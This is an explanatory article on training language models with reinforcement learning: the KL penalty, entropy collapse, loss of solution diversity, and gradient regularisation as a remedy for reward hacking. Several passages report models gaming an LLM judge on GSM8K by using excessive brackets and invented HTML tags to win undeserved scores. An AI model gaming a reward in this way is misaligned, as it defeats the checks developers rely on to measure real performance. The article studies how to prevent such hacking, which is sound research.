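Developers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards, to let the model move further from its starting point. The Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. Ackermann and colleagues add that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance, but that dropping it risks reward hacking when the score comes from a reward model or a judge. The vendor Applied Compute claims that most modern training recipes use neither a KL penalty nor an explicit entropy bonus.

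Comparing the finished models cannot isolate the penalty's effect, because the training recipes also differ in their starting models, data and algorithms. Dropping the penalty is also easier to defend when the score comes from checking the answer, since that score stays fairly accurate however far the model moves from its starting point.

### Entropy falls as scores rise

The best-known measurements come from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems with checkable answers, and set the KL penalty to zero by default. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. They fitted the relation

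R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is the score on test problems and a and b depend on the model and data. When entropy reaches zero, the score reaches a ceiling of b − a. Lowering entropy from 0.5 to 0 raises the score by 0.65a, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0 adds only 0.11a, so a model with little entropy left has little more to gain. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

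Entropy falls when training rewards tokens that are already likely. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its entropy is 0.33. Rewarding the likely token until its probability is 0.95 lowers entropy to 0.20, whereas rewarding the other until its probability is 0.2 raises it to 0.50. Cui and colleagues found that likely answers tended to be the better ones throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

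But scores can rise without entropy falling. When Jin and colleagues used their adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, accuracy on a maths competition (AIME 2024) still rose, and ended higher than without the bonus. In their models, trained only on maths, the correlation between entropy and average score was −0.89 on a coding test, 0.63 on an instruction-following test and 0.09 on 500 maths problems. Cui and colleagues warn that the relation they found may not be universal, since others have seen different patterns.

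Preserving entropy often helps, but not reliably. Cui's group also developed KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty only to the tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy. KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven maths tests from 45.8 to 52.2, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a results page for the same work. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71 per cent of the 500 maths problems.

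The timing of the randomness may matter more than the amount left at the end. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that models with more entropy over the whole of training tended to do better on test problems. Runs that differed in entropy only in their last steps performed about the same. This suggests that the benefit comes from exploration during training, which gives no reason to keep the finished policy random.

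Some of the entropy loss is unintended. Many training methods stop raising or lowering a token's probability once it has changed by a set ratio. Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding log-probabilities to a common 16-bit format makes the computed ratio too large on average. For example, equally likely errors of +0.1 and −0.1 in the logarithm multiply the ratio by 1.005 on average. Increases therefore stop too early and decreases too late, which makes it harder for rare tokens to become common. A finished model may be nearly deterministic partly because of this rounding.

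### Variety among equally good answers

In theory, a KL penalty preserves the reference model's variety among correct answers. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct program a reward of 0 and a failed one −1. The optimal policy then multiplies each failed program's weight by e^(−1/τ) and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. If 1 per cent of the reference model's programs are correct and τ = 0.1, about 99.5 per cent of the optimal policy's programs are correct. The paper's method trains towards this policy and solved more competition problems within ten attempts than a standard method, as checked by running tests.

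Without a penalty, training can reduce variety even when several answers are equally good. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses the logit of each answer, the number that a softmax turns into a probability. In the simplest case, the logit rises at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and each earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn nothing. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but their logits rise at rates of 0.12 and 0.04, so the more common one gains probability relative to the other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have seen policies narrow in this way in many domains.

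In practice, a KL penalty preserves variety only under some conditions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves variety if the starting model is reasonably capable, but lowers training accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares the penalty with replay, which retrains the model on varied correct solutions found earlier in training. The table gives results for a small model at the strongest penalty tested, τ = 0.3.

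| Task | Diversity: KL / replay | Solved within 8 attempts: KL / replay |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | 0.931 / 0.557 | 82.5% / 79.7% |
| MathIR | 0.099 / 0.039 | 20.7% / 81.6% |

The starting model already had a diversity score of 0.91 on PantryPlan, so a penalty for moving away from it preserved plenty of variety. On MathIR, the same penalty prevented the model from learning to solve most of the problems.

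Some researchers propose reversing the KL divergence. The forward version averages over the reference model's answers, rather than the trained policy's as the usual version does, so it heavily penalises the policy for abandoning any answer the reference model gives. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), training with the forward version led to several styles of solution, while the usual version led to one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that rewarding the policy for covering all the valid answers could avoid the collapse.

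Neither version preserves much variety when one strategy scores clearly higher. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under the forward version, the probability left for all other strategies is at most

(τ/gap) × (their probability under the reference model),

where the gap is the smallest difference in reward between the best strategy and any other. Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, the gap is 0.1 and τ = 0.01. The lower-scoring strategy keeps about 4.8 per cent of the probability under the forward version and 0.005 per cent under the usual one. If the proxy overrates one of the strategies by slightly more than 0.1, either penalty can still let the wrong strategy take over.

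Variety among answers with equal scores doesn't remove errors. Among those answers, a KL penalty keeps the ratio of wrong to correct the same as in the reference model, as a quantilizer does. Suppose 20 per cent of the reference model's answers are correct and another 2 per cent are wrong but pass the checker. A KL-penalised policy that produces only passing answers is then wrong about 9 per cent of the time, while a policy that collapses onto one passing answer is either always right or always wrong.

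### Seeking flat regions of the proxy

Ackermann and colleagues propose a remedy for exploitable proxies that doesn't involve spreading. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy score, where a small change to an answer would make the score fall steeply. If true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between answers, two answers a distance δ apart can differ by at most Lδ in true reward. Any larger difference in their proxy scores must be partly error.

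Their method, called gradient regularisation, maximises

expected proxy reward − γ × (length of the policy gradient)²,

where the policy gradient measures how fast expected proxy reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters. The penalty steers training towards broad, flat regions, where the score depends less on small changes. Training with added noise can avoid a narrow spike in a similar way.

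They tested this on GSM8K, using either a rule that checks the answer and its format or a small language model judge that was given the correct answer. The table gives true accuracy on test problems by the trained model's parameter count.

| Training method | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
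| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the reward came from the rule, the KL penalty lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger. When it came from the judge, training without the penalty destroyed nearly all of the larger model's ability, while training with it kept accuracy above its starting level. The unpenalised models had learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags.

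Gradient regularisation did best in all four cases. It also did best with learned reward models for general requests, winning 59.2 per cent of comparisons for a model with 3 billion parameters, against 52.8 per cent with a KL penalty and 44.2 per cent with neither. But the language model that judged those comparisons had also supplied the preferences for training the reward model, so the win rate is only a rough measure of true value. The clearest evidence of hacking comes from GSM8K, where developers can check answers without a proxy.

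Another experiment separates the course of training from the final amount of spread. The researchers periodically reset the KL penalty's reference to the current model. In theory, if each round is fully optimised, i rounds produce the same policy as a single penalty with τ/i. Yet resetting the reference earned a higher true reward than any strength of fixed penalty they tried. A fixed "gold" reward model, like the one Gao and colleagues used, scored the true reward. The researchers attribute the gain to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate.

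The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions and normally distributed noise, which don't describe text well. The method also doesn't protect against a reward-model flaw that is broad and flat. A reward model that overrates every long answer may have such a flaw, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could then make hacking worse.

### Errors that hardly affect training

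Wrong scores for rare outputs are one kind of harmless error, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* describes a second. If a wrong answer's score is too high but still below the starting policy's average, its advantage is negative, so training will usually lower its probability anyway.

Some errors in the proxy reward even help training. Suppose a fully correct answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a partly correct one has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.3, and all other answers earn 0. The average reward is 0.16, so the partly correct answer's logit rises about 12 times as fast as the correct one's, and training can stall on the partly correct answer for a long time. Mistakenly scoring that answer 0 prevents this.

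In the result about rare outputs, the starting policy plays a role similar to that of a base distribution, but the guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. If scores are wrong by up to 1 and the largest feature length is 1, the guarantee keeps the change in the policy within 1 per cent for one unit of training time only when the affected outputs have a total starting probability of at most about 9 in 10 million. For two units, the limit is about 4 in 100 billion. The proofs also assume a single prompt, a simple softmax policy and exact gradients. The exploits that defeat a KL penalty under heavy tails may be too rare to turn up in training, but less extreme ones can, as the brackets and HTML tags did on GSM8K.

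### Whether to accept the cost

Google DeepMind judged in 2025 that uniformly limiting optimisation reduces performance too much. The GSM8K results with a rule-based reward partly support this, especially for the smaller model. A developer can use the softmax bound to limit the loss of proxy reward in advance, but still has to weigh that loss against the harm from a flaw in that reward.

The GSM8K results give a rough estimate of when a KL penalty is worth using if developers don't know whether their reward will behave like the rule or like the judge. For the larger model, the penalty lowers accuracy by 0.5 points with a rule-like reward and raises it by 53.6 with a judge-like one, so it is worth using if the chance of a judge-like reward is above about 1 per cent. For the smaller model, it lowers accuracy by 7.9 points and raises it by 3.5, so the chance would have to be above 69 per cent.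 These thresholds come from one task and very few training runs, and the calculation treats every wrong answer as equally bad. When a hacked answer could do serious harm, a much smaller chance of hacking would justify the same loss of accuracy.

Developers can drop the KL penalty on tasks where they can check answers reliably. When a learned proxy supplies the score, they can keep the penalty or try gradient regularisation instead.
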